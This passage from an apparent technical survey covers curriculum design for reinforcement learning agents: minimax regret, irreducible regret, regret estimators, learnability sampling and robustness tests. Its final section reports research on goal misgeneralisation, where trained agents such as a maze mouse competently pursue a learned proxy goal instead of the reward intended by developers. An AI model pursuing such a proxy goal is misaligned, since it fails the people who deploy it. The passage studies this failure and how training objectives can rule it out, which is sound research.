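The largest possible regret on a visible level is 2, which an agent incurs by pulling a wrong lever every time. An agent that always does this still satisfies minimax regret, because 2 is below 19.7. The guarantee therefore does not restrict the agent's behaviour on visible levels.

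The factor of ten is not essential. If the rewards were 1 and −1 on hidden levels too, guessing would give a regret of about 1.97. The bound would then require the agent to pull the correct visible lever at least one time in 64, which it could do by guessing at random.

### What happened in training

Beukman and colleagues compared three methods. The first was robust level replay, the method from the PAIRED experiments that trains only on stored high-regret levels. The second stored the levels where the agent's return was lowest. The third was their own fix, ReMiDi, which the next part explains.

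In the lever game, robust replay trained almost entirely on hidden levels. Its agent solved about one hidden level in 64, which is the best possible rate, but it failed on the visible levels, where it pulled levers more or less at random. ReMiDi's agent did equally well on the hidden levels and solved every visible one, although both agents satisfied minimax regret.

The maze results were similar. When half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes, robust replay trained almost exclusively on those and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. In another experiment, levels could include a blindfold that blanked out everything the agent saw. Robust replay concentrated on the blindfolded levels, but its agent still solved many of the test mazes without the blindfold, perhaps because a blindfolded agent still has to learn to explore. ReMiDi outperformed both other methods in each experiment.

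In one type of level, the simulated robot had to walk forward while the level distorted its actions. The other type ended after a single action and gave a reward of 10,000 or −10,000, depending on whether one component of that action had the correct sign. The robot could not observe which sign was correct, and guessing leaves a regret of 10,000, far more than walking badly can cause. The next table gives the trained robots' average returns for walking without distortion.

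| Robot | Robust level replay | Lowest-return levels | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| HalfCheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

The regret calculation here was not quite exact, because it used what a policy trained without distortion could earn as the best achievable return on a distorted level.

Beukman and colleagues designed all of these tasks to contain irreducible regret, so the results show that stagnation can happen but not how often it does. They say stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those, one policy can do well on every level. The inaccuracy of the usual regret estimates may also have helped prevent it, in which case better estimates would make stagnation more likely.

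Something similar later happened by accident in *PROWL* (2026), which trains a world model, a network that predicts the results of an agent's actions, against an adversary that looks for actions whose results the model predicts badly. Under one setting, the adversary kept the measured regret high by moving the camera wildly, which raised the prediction error without giving the model anything it could learn.

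Training for language models could have the same problem. *Frontier Learning* (2026) selects problems with a score equal to 1 minus the model's success rate, or 0 if the model never solves the problem, so impossible problems correctly score 0. But yes-or-no questions that the model could only guess at would keep scoring about 0.5 however long training continued. They would also get the highest possible score under $p(1-p)$, the learnability measure in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), where $p$ is the success rate.

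### Solving the game again on the remaining levels

Beukman and colleagues' repair keeps the minimax regret guarantee and adds further requirements to it. They call the resulting objective Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. In its ideal form, training proceeds in rounds:

1. Solve the ordinary minimax regret game, and note which levels the adversary uses at equilibrium.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour after every sequence of observations and actions that can occur when it plays those levels.
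3. Remove those levels and solve the game again on the rest. The policy may change only where its behaviour is not yet fixed.
4. Repeat until the adversaries have used every level.

In the lever game, the first round fixes the policy at uniform guessing on levels where the answer is hidden. Levels where the answer is visible produce observations that never occur on the hidden-answer levels, so the policy can still change its behaviour on them, and the second round trains it to pull the correct lever.

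A smaller experiment measures the benefit when the remaining levels also involve guessing. It has six one-step levels, arranged in three pairs that each contain two identical-looking levels needing opposite actions. In one pair, the reward is 1 or −1 on both levels, so the best policy has a regret of 1.0. In each of the other pairs, the rewards are ±0.7 on one level and ±0.1 on the other. Choosing the correct action for the ±0.7 level seven times out of eight reduces the largest regret in such a pair to 0.175, but the overall bound allows anything up to 1.0. Ordinary minimax regret training reached the overall bound but not the best achievable regret on the other two pairs, while ReMiDi reached the best achievable regret on all three.

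The refinement theorem has three parts. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy after round $i$, and let $\Theta'_i$ be the levels that the adversaries used in earlier rounds. First, $\pi_i$ is still a minimax regret policy over the whole set. Second, its regret on each level in $\Theta'_i$ is the same as when an adversary used that level. Third, its worst regret on the remaining levels is no higher than before:

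$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta\setminus\Theta'_i}\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi_i)\;\le\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta\setminus\Theta'_i}\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi_{i-1}).$$

The inequality holds because the previous policy is always an option in the new round, so the agent never has to accept a worse one. The theorem does not guarantee a strict improvement, or the lowest regret possible on the remaining levels alone. For example, suppose a third T-maze looks like the other two, has its goal on the left, and gives a reward of 0.2 for success and 0 for failure. Always turning left would give zero regret there, but the first round has already committed the agent to a coin flip at that junction, so its regret stays at 0.1.

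Beukman and colleagues show that reapplying minimax regret after every observation can destroy the original guarantee. Suppose the agent is on level A or level B, sees a signal that is right 99% of the time, and must then bet \$100 on which level it is on. If it follows the signal, it earns \$98 on average, and its regret is only \$2 on either level. But an agent that recomputes minimax regret after seeing the signal considers both levels possible and ignores how likely each one is. It therefore flips a coin, which raises its regret to \$100. The repair avoids this by changing behaviour only after observations that never occur in the earlier rounds.

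The theorem requires each round to reach a Nash equilibrium, which training may not do, and it requires knowing which observations each level can produce under the current policy. There could also be as many rounds as levels. In their experiments, Beukman and colleagues used two to four rounds, each with a fixed amount of training. To check whether a new level was distinguishable, they replayed the agent's actions on the stored levels and compared the observations, which works because these environments have no chance events.

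For environments with chance events, they suggest including the random seed in the level's description. However, measuring regret separately for each seed can create more irreducible regret, as in the earlier bridge example.

The tested version of ReMiDi also uses a single network instead of a separate policy for each round. It updates the network only on the parts of an episode that earlier levels could not have produced, but these updates can still change behaviour elsewhere, and the method does not check for this. The experiments therefore support the idea behind the repair, but the theorem's guarantee does not strictly apply to the trained agents.

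### When the curriculum distorts beliefs

Beukman and colleagues also prove that, after any observations that can occur, their ideal policy acts as if it had used Bayes' rule to update a belief about which level it is on. But that belief starts from how often the adversary chooses each level, which may be nothing like how often the level really occurs.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, study the harm this can do. After a history $\tau$ of observations and actions, the probability of level $\theta$ is

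$$P(\theta\mid\tau)\propto P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta).$$

If the history reveals the level, the starting probabilities $P(\theta)$ no longer matter, as long as training includes every level that can occur in reality. If the history does not reveal the level, a curriculum that changes those probabilities can change which action is best.

In the main example, an agent passes through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. The apple is correct 70% of the time and then earns 3, while the banana is correct the rest of the time and then earns 10. The agent never sees which is correct. Its better choice is always the banana, which earns 3.0 on average, compared with 2.1 for always choosing the apple.

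A policy that chooses the apple with probability $a$ has a regret of $3(1-a)$ when the apple is correct and $10a$ when the banana is. Exact minimax regret makes these equal at $a=3/13$, or about 23%, which earns 2.79 on average, a small loss. But if the apple were correct 95% of the time, always choosing it would earn 2.85, while the minimax regret policy would earn only 1.04. It would still choose the apple 23% of the time, because $a$ does not depend on how often each fruit is correct, even when the developer knows those frequencies.

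In training, robust replay did worse than this calculation suggests, because the curriculum kept switching which fruit was usually correct and the agent never settled on a choice. Domain randomisation used the true frequencies, but the agent struggled to learn to get through the rooms, and its average return levelled off at about 1.0. The best method, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, let the curriculum choose the rooms but always sampled which fruit was correct at the true frequencies.

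Naive grounding has a drawback when the hidden fact affects the whole episode. Suppose a car must drive on roads with occasional black ice, which it cannot see. Drawing ice at its true, low rate gives the car little practice on it, while adding more ice may train it to drive as if ice were everywhere. Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR) is meant to provide the practice without this bias. The curriculum chooses the track, which may be very icy. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact physical state and redraws the ice on the road ahead, based on the true frequencies and the ice the car has already encountered. The car learns from what happens in the second simulator, while the episode continues on the original track.

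In the experiment, each tile of track had about a 6% chance of ice on average under normal conditions. The next table gives average returns on the Formula One circuits.

| Share of icy tiles | Domain randomisation | Robust replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
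| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding in normal conditions and did better on icy tracks. Robust replay was worst throughout because it showed the car less ice than domain randomisation did, not because it made the car too cautious. It probably showed less ice because returns are higher on clear tracks, so the car can fall further short of the best possible return there.

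SAMPLR's guarantee also uses a different benchmark. At equilibrium, the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result in the situations it meets on every level, including rare ones, but an action's value is averaged over all the levels consistent with the agent's observations. Always choosing the banana therefore has zero regret even on a level where the apple is correct, because the policy is no longer compared with an oracle that knows the hidden fact.

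Beukman and colleagues object that SAMPLR assumes the curriculum keeps every real level, whereas a regret-maximising adversary may drop all the ordinary mazes. SAMPLR also needs a simulator that can reset to any state, and the developer must know which hidden facts matter and how common they are. Agents Lab's *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* argues that developers can rarely meet the last two requirements.

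A curriculum can also mislead an agent by breaking the link between what the agent sees and a hidden variable that affects its reward. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of a box that earns the agent 10 if pushed to a goal while yellow and −10 if pushed there while blue. A hidden variable sets both the colour and the reward, and makes the box blue three quarters of the time. If a curriculum paints every box yellow without changing the hidden variable, pushing a yellow box earns $0.25\times10-0.75\times10=-5$ on average. The agent learns never to push, although pushing a yellow box in the real task always earns 10. Agents trained with several existing curriculum methods, including prioritised level replay, failed in this way. The paper's remedy is to let the curriculum edit only features that have no further bearing on the agent's later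 rewards, given what it observes and does. This requires a causal diagram, but not the true frequencies.

Agents Lab raises a broader objection about levels that never appear in training. Suppose blue tiles lead to the goal on every level, but one training level also has a shortcut over black tiles. An agent that recognises each training level and has memorised its fastest route has zero regret on all of them. An agent that always follows the blue tiles misses the shortcut and has some regret, so exact minimax regret over the training levels rules it out, even though only this agent would succeed on a new level. The group's method, Data-Regularised Environment Design, generates new levels that resemble a starting set of realistic ones. On harder levels with the same regularities, its agents did two to three times as well as those from the next best method.

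## Robot navigation: when estimated regret stops tracking regret

Beukman and colleagues could compute regret exactly or almost exactly because they designed their tasks to allow it. In most tasks, nobody knows the best achievable return on a level, so level replay and ACCEL rank stored levels by a substitute that is easier to compute. In a simulated robot navigation task, the two usual substitutes favoured levels that the robot had already mastered.

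### Two substitutes for regret

Both substitutes rely on a value function $V$, a network that learns alongside the policy. From an observation $o$, it predicts how much discounted reward the current policy will still collect. Positive value loss (PVL) measures how far the agent exceeds these predictions over an episode of length $T$:

$$\text{PVL}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Big),\qquad \delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(o_{k+1})-V(o_k).$$

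The prediction error $\delta_k$ is the reward received at step $k$ plus the value predicted for the next observation, minus the value predicted for the current one. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the inner sum is the total reward from step $t$ onwards minus $V(o_t)$. The maximum with zero discards every step from which the agent did worse than predicted.

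Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) replaces the reward just collected with $R_{\max}$, the highest return the agent has ever obtained on that level:

$$\text{MaxMC}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\big).$$

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) attributes the change to bias in PVL, whose target depends on the current policy, which may be far from optimal. Using $R_{\max}$, the highest return the agent has achieved so far, removes some of that bias, but $R_{\max}$ equals the best achievable return only if the agent has already achieved it. Mead and colleagues add that MaxMC suits only tasks where all the reward comes at the end, because $R_{\max}$ covers the whole episode while $V$ covers only the reward still to come.

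MaxMC can score a level the agent has mastered above one it has never solved. The version in *PACE* (2026) scores a level by $R_{\max}-V(s_0)$, the agent's best return so far minus the value predicted at the start of the episode. Suppose the agent always earns 1 on one level, but the value network predicts only 0.6. The score is $1-0.6=0.4$. On a solvable level that the agent has never solved, its best return is 0 and the network predicts 0.1, so the score is $-0.1$. The true regrets are 0 and 1, so MaxMC puts the two levels in the wrong order. PVL at the first step does the same, with scores of 0.4 and 0.

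Even a perfect value network would stop the mastered level from ranking first, but the scores would still not show that the unsolved level has the largest regret. The network would predict 1 for the mastered level and 0 for the unsolved one, so both would score zero under either formula.

### What the scores selected

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both scores in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot must reach a goal on a cluttered map of 11 by 11 metres. The robot receives the direction of the goal, its own speed, and laser rangefinder readings of the distance to obstacles, up to 6 metres. It earns 4 points for reaching the goal and loses 4 for a collision, with small rewards and penalties along the way.

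The scores were computed by running the best agent trained by level replay with MaxMC on 2,500 levels. These were chosen from random levels the agent had already been run on, with equal numbers in each tenth of the range of success rates. MaxMC had a slight positive correlation with success rate, which is the wrong direction because regret falls as success rises on solvable levels. It had no correlation with "learnability", which measures whether the agent solves a level sometimes but not always. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but its scores varied so much that mastered levels still ranked alongside useful ones.

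Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is poor value estimates, because the robot sees little of the map. As an extreme case, suppose all levels look alike at the start, so the network predicts a value of 0.6 for every one, and success earns a reward of 1. The next table gives the average scores at the first step, where $p$ is the success rate.

| Level | $p$ | True regret | MaxMC | PVL | $p(1-p)$ |
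|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Solved one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

PVL is now proportional to the success rate, and MaxMC only distinguishes levels the agent has solved at least once from those it has never solved. This happens even if 0.6 is the best possible prediction from the first observation. A real robot learns more about the level as it moves, which would weaken this pattern.

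The levels stored during training are consistent with this account. Averaged over training, the agents' success rate on these levels was 84% or 85% for replay and 94% or 97% for ACCEL, depending on which score was used. The agents therefore did much of their training on levels from which they had little left to learn.

### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), does not estimate regret. It scores each level by

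$$\text{learnability}=p(1-p),$$

a measure they take from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues. It is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. They interpret $p$ as the chance that the agent has a success to learn from and $1-p$ as the room left for improvement. There is also a simple mathematical reason for the formula. If a single parameter $x$ controls the success rate through the logistic curve $p=1/(1+e^{-x})$, the slope $dp/dx$ is exactly $p(1-p)$. A small change to the policy then has the most effect on levels it solves half the time, and almost none on levels it nearly always or nearly never solves.

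The method runs the current policy on thousands of random levels, without learning from them, and keeps those with the highest $p(1-p)$. It then trains for a while on levels drawn from this set, sometimes mixed with new random ones, and repeats both stages. On average the agent solved the selected levels 59% of the time. The extra runs add little time when a simulator can run thousands of levels in parallel. Training for single-robot navigation took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL. Where simulation is slow, the extra runs could add much more time.

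The shape of the score matters somewhat. A score that treated all partly solved levels equally still beat replay and ACCEL on navigation, though by less than $p(1-p)$ did. Moving the peak from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 improved performance slightly, but moving it to 0.99 made performance much worse. The drop at 0.99 supports the diagnosis, because a peak there concentrates training on nearly mastered levels.

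### Testing on the worst levels

Most earlier studies tested agents on a few hand-designed mazes, which say little about worst cases. Rutherford and colleagues instead drew 10,000 random levels, all solvable, and measured success on the $\alpha$% where each agent did worst. Statisticians call this kind of average the conditional value at risk (CVaR). If $W_\alpha$ is the set of worst levels and $p_\theta(\pi)$ the policy's success rate on level $\theta$, then

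$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\frac{1}{|W_\alpha|}\sum_{\theta\in W_\alpha}p_\theta(\pi).$$

At $\alpha=100$, the CVaR is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ shrinks until it covers only one level, the CVaR becomes the worst result in the sample. Every level in the test is solvable, so if regret counts only success and failure, one minus the CVaR is also the average regret on the levels it covers.

The test runs the agent ten times on every level to find the worst levels, then runs it again on those levels to measure its success rate. The second set of runs is necessary because some levels look bad only by chance. For example, if an agent had an 80% chance of success on every level, its average success rate on the 100 worst levels would be about 43% in the first set of runs and about 80% in the second.

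As with the Go programs, methods with similar average performance differed in robustness. On single-robot navigation, all methods had similar average success, but SFL did better on the worst levels over a wide range of $\alpha$. In the standard maze task, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes, but SFL did clearly better on the worst random ones. This advantage disappeared in mazes with half as many walls.

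Rutherford and colleagues also trained an agent using an oracle method, which scored levels by $1-p$, a measure close to true regret, and chose only from solvable levels. It was the only method to match SFL on both the worst navigation levels and the hand-designed test set, so the problem was the estimates, not regret itself. When the same score was used to choose from all random levels, training went badly, because impossible levels have $p=0$ and received the highest score. The oracle method therefore depended on knowing which levels were solvable. A path-finding program can work this out for a map, but it is much harder to know in most tasks.

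CVaR measured on a random sample of levels is still not a guarantee, because the sample can miss rare types of level. If a type makes up one in 10,000 levels, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of that type. For a type that makes up one in a million, the chance is about 99%. An adversary searching the same space could find either type.

### Levels that the agent never solves

SFL gives a solvable level with $p=0$ a score of zero, the same as an impossible or a mastered level, although the policy's regret on it is the largest possible. Suppose every level is solvable, and a policy always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. Every level then has a learnability of zero, so SFL does not prioritise the levels the policy fails, even though its worst-case regret is 1. Training can therefore stall at a policy that is not a solution to the exact minimax regret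 objective.

Training on partly solved levels can teach skills that carry over to levels the agent has never solved, so it may later start to solve some of them. But the method doesn't guarantee this, and a hard level unlike all the others might never contribute usefully to training. SFL did well on the worst of the sampled levels, but no minimax theorem extends that result to levels outside the sample.

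Earlier theorems about minimax regret assumed that training reaches an equilibrium. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* proves that one training procedure converges over a finite set of levels when the score is true regret, or any other score that sets the adversary directly against the agent. It converges only to a local equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by small changes, so a distant and much better policy may exist. The proof does not cover learnability, because an adversary seeking levels with $p$ near one half is not simply trying to lower the agent's return. The practical version uses a generalised form of learnability, the variance of returns on a level, and drops some of the proof's assumptions because it works better without them, so the convergence guarantee does not apply to it.

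One way to deal with the ambiguity of a zero success rate is to learn which levels are solvable. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, do this for simulated robots that must stay out of unsafe states. They aim for the largest set of starting conditions in which one policy can always stay safe. Without chance events, a single safe run proves that a condition is feasible, but repeated failures don't prove that it is infeasible. They therefore train a classifier on a mixture of results from the current policy and conditions that some past policy survived, which are always labelled feasible. If the two sources contribute equally at a condition that a past policy survived, the ideal classifier gives that condition a probability of at least one half of being feasible, even if the current policy fails there every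 time. It gives an infeasible condition a probability of zero.

Training is then split between conditions that no policy has yet survived and conditions where the agent has lost a skill. On challenging starting conditions, the resulting policies stayed safe in over 50% more cases than those of the best existing method. However, the policy receives the condition as an input, so this problem lacks the hidden differences between levels that cause irreducible regret.

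An agent can also fail a level for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, use a language model to write new levels for a survival game and use learnability to choose which levels to build on. The game gives small rewards for easy tasks such as gathering food, and an agent that pursues these can ignore the level's goal, so its success rate is zero on a level it might have solved. They added a large bonus for reaching the goal, partly to make the success rate meaningful again. Their agents' average return was 17% higher than the strongest earlier method's, though using learnability to choose levels was only one part of the system.

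### How estimation errors weaken the guarantee

An estimate of regret can be wrong and still be useful, provided the error has a limit. Suppose the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of true regret for every policy on every level, and let $r^*$ be the smallest achievable worst-case regret. A policy that minimises the largest estimated regret then has a true regret of at most

$$r^*+2\varepsilon.$$

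One $\varepsilon$ allows for underestimating the regret of the chosen policy, and the other for overestimating that of the best one. In the first example, MaxMC estimated a regret of −0.1 for a level whose true regret was 1. The error of 1.1 is larger than the maximum possible regret in that task, which is 1, so the bound is uninformative. Two newer estimators are designed to estimate regret more accurately.

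*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds a second kind of error to PVL. A separate network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the new regret estimate is $\text{PVL}+\alpha A$, where $A$ is the network's average prediction error over the episode and $\alpha$ is a weight. TRACED also favours levels with high "co-learnability", meaning that the estimated regret of other levels fell after the agent trained on them.

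On 12 unfamiliar mazes, TRACED agents succeeded 66% of the time after 10,000 training updates, compared with 54% for ACCEL and 45% for robust level replay. After 20,000 updates, ACCEL had reached 60% and robust level replay 65%, so TRACED's clearest gain is in training speed. TRACED also did about as well as SFL on the worst levels in a multi-robot version of JaxNav, although that comparison used only three runs and a shortened training schedule.

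It is hard to tell which part of TRACED helps. In one set of maze results, removing the prediction error cut success from 70% to 40%, while removing co-learnability cut it only to 65%. In another set, which appears to test the same two changes, success was 60% without prediction error and 50% without co-learnability. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 100 reduced success to 7%, so prediction error is a poor guide when it dominates the score.

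Cho and colleagues do offer a bound:

$$\big|\text{Regret}-(\text{PVL}+\alpha A)\big|\le C_0+|c-\alpha|\,A.$$

The constant $c$ depends on how sharply value can change between similar states, and is generally unknown. $C_0$ covers all the other errors, including those of PVL itself, and nothing limits its size. The proof also has a gap. It shows that errors in predicting the next state account for at most $cA$ of the missing regret, but they may account for none of it, for instance if the network mispredicts a detail irrelevant to reaching the goal. With $c=\alpha=1$ and $A=0.5$, the inequality implies that the new term introduces no error, even though it may have raised the estimate by 0.5 when prediction errors accounted for none of the missing regret. The proof supports only a limit of $C_0+(c+\alpha)A$, which is looser than the paper's own bound for PVL alone.

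Mead and colleagues' estimator, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), starts from a sounder inequality. In an environment without chance events, an agent can always repeat the actions it took up to some step $k$ and then carry on with its usual policy. The optimal policy must do at least as well as the best of these options, so

$$\text{Regret}\;\ge\;\max_k\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_i+\gamma^kV(s_k)\Big]-V(s_0).$$

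Suppose an agent starts in a state worth 0.5, moves to one worth 0.8, and then moves by mistake to one worth 0.2. If there is no discounting and no reward along the way, its regret is at least 0.3, because it could have reached the state worth 0.8 every time.

This holds only if $V$ gives the current policy's true values. A learned network may overestimate the value of the middle state, and the "lower bound" can then exceed the true regret. The score that Mead and colleagues use also departs from the inequality, because it replaces $V(s_0)$ with estimates based on what happened next and averages over the whole episode. This rewards levels where the agent did worse than predicted, the reverse of PVL. If the network predicted 0.6 everywhere, as in the earlier table, the score would be roughly proportional to $1-p$. Impossible levels would then rank highest, so Mead and colleagues set the score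 to zero for any level the agent has never solved. As with SFL, the score then misses levels that are solvable but that the agent has never solved.

The next table gives average success rates on hand-designed test levels. In Sokoban, the agent must push boxes onto marked squares.

| Training method | Mazes | Mazes with key and door | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
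| SFL | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Replay with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Replay with PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Replay with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

In the mazes with a key, changing only the score, to MNA, raised replay's performance from far below that of domain randomisation to well above it. MNA was much better at picking out the few random mazes that require the key. In Sokoban, MaxMC was better than MNA with ACCEL and equal to it with replay. Mead and colleagues suggest that a score that favours difficult levels is less useful there because most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are hard. SFL, the strongest method in Rutherford and colleagues' tests, solved almost no Sokoban levels.

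Mead and colleagues state no theorem about MNA's error, so neither new estimator provides an $\varepsilon$ for the bound above. The estimators' advantage over the older scores is empirical, and in MNA's case it depends on the task. *PACE* scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters, instead of estimating regret. This avoids ranking levels by the value network's errors, but training on a level where the agent never earns reward will probably change the policy little, however large the level's regret.

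## Cheese in the corner: rare situations and learned proxy goals

A policy that fails on an unfamiliar level may have lost its competence, for instance by getting stuck against a wall. Or it may competently pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this second failure goal misgeneralisation, and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

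In one experiment, a simulated mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The walls changed from maze to maze, but during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and ran to the corner. It had learned a proxy goal. Going to the corner had earned the same reward as going to the cheese in every training maze, so nothing in training favoured one goal over the other.

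The same thing happened in a video game called CoinRun. The coin stood at the right-hand end of every training level, and the trained agent generally ran past coins in other places. Putting the coin somewhere random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the maze, when the cheese could appear anywhere in a region near the corner during training, the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

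Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the true goal or that give more frequent feedback. This differs from exploiting a flawed reward, which earns a high score, because the mouse scores badly on the cheese reward as soon as the cheese moves.

One test for telling whether an agent has lost its competence or is competently pursuing the wrong goal compares two probabilities of its trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions it produced. These are $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, the probability that an agent pursuing a goal would act this way, averaged over possible goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, the same probability averaged over policies that pursue no goal. If reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is usually larger, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the old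 goal location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost.

A "goal" in this sense summarises behaviour, and parts of a single agent can imply different goals. The CoinRun agent's value network gave the highest value to standing against the end wall. But in a test where the agent could pass through that wall, it kept walking right all 114 times it got there.

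### Distinguishing levels

Langosco and colleagues mostly studied training levels on which the proxy never failed. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study what happens when the proxy occasionally fails during training because the cheese isn't in the corner.

A level is called non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Examples include a maze with the cheese in the corner and a maze where walls cut off the cheese. In the second maze, every policy earns zero reward, so training there cannot discourage any of them.

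A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has regret greater than $C$ under the true goal. Suppose the cheese is in the middle of the maze and the proxy goal rewards only the first visit to the corner. A mouse that runs to the corner and stays there is optimal for the proxy goal but never gets the cheese. A mouse that touches the corner and then fetches the cheese is also optimal for the proxy goal and has little regret, but the level is still $C$-distinguishing if the first mouse's regret exceeds $C$.

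Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment, where $\beta > \alpha$. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

### Average reward and the 0.1% of levels that matter

The first theorem applies when returns lie between 0 and 1 and the policy can see which level it is on. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls short of the best true return there by more than $\beta C$.

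The proof constructs the policy. On each distinguishing level, it follows a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal and has a regret above $C$. On every other level it follows any policy that is optimal for the proxy goal, which by definition costs nothing under the true goal. Its average loss in training is therefore at most

$$\alpha\cdot 1+(1-\alpha)\cdot 0=\alpha\le\varepsilon.$$

In deployment it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of levels, which gives the stated shortfall.

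If the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction $\alpha=0.001$ of training mazes, a mouse that earns nothing in those mazes lowers its average training return by at most 0.001. That is a tenth of a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.01$, and the mouse would stay within the tolerance until such mazes made up 1% of training. If every deployment level is distinguishing with $C=0.9$, the same mouse falls more than 0.9 short of the best return in deployment.

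Much more accurate optimisation would remove the problem. Average regret on the distinguishing levels can be as high as $\varepsilon/\alpha$, so when $\alpha$ is 0.001, training would have to get within 0.00001 of the best average return to guarantee that this regret is at most 0.01. An exact maximiser would have no regret on any level with a nonzero probability of appearing, so the problem comes from the combination of rare levels and approximate training.

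The theorem shows that a bad policy can pass, but whether training will find it depends on the network and on what it learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to fetch objects of a particular colour and shape, most of them on two different objects in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects. The agents tended to follow shape more than colour. They were still drawn to features from the first training stage after a second stage in which the target lacked those features. Their choices were consistent enough that one score per object for each agent predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. A developer may therefore be able to anticipate some proxy goals, but the average-reward objective does not exclude them.

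### Why minimax regret excludes the proxy

By the second theorem, if a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, then its average return under any distribution over the set of levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for that distribution.

Because the policy can see the level, a single policy can act optimally on each one, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum satisfies

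$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)\;\le\;0+\varepsilon.$$

Its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, so any average of those regrets is also at most $\varepsilon$, regardless of the shares $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a mouse that could earn 0.9 by fetching the cheese can fail to fetch it on at most about 1% of its runs in that maze, even if the maze comes up only one time in a million.

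The proof also doesn't involve a proxy goal, so the bound applies equally to losses from incompetence. The bound doesn't need the gap between success and failure returns that Dennis and colleagues' theorem requires, because it limits the return without guaranteeing success.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. If a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every distribution, its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, because for each level there is a distribution that puts all its weight on it. A developer who wants protection against every possible shift within the set therefore needs an approximate minimax regret policy, whatever method produces it, though a weaker guarantee is enough if the developer can predict the deployment distribution.

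The same $\varepsilon$ represents very different amounts of training success in the two theorems. Getting within 0.01 of the best return on every level is much harder than getting within 0.01 on average, and the second theorem does not imply that training will achieve this.

### When the adversary misses the worst case

In practice a search algorithm has to find the bad levels. Suppose training stops with a policy $\pi$ and an adversary that draws levels from a distribution $\Lambda$. The policy's average regret on $\Lambda$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, and the adversary could raise that average by at most $\delta$ if it chose levels better. Then

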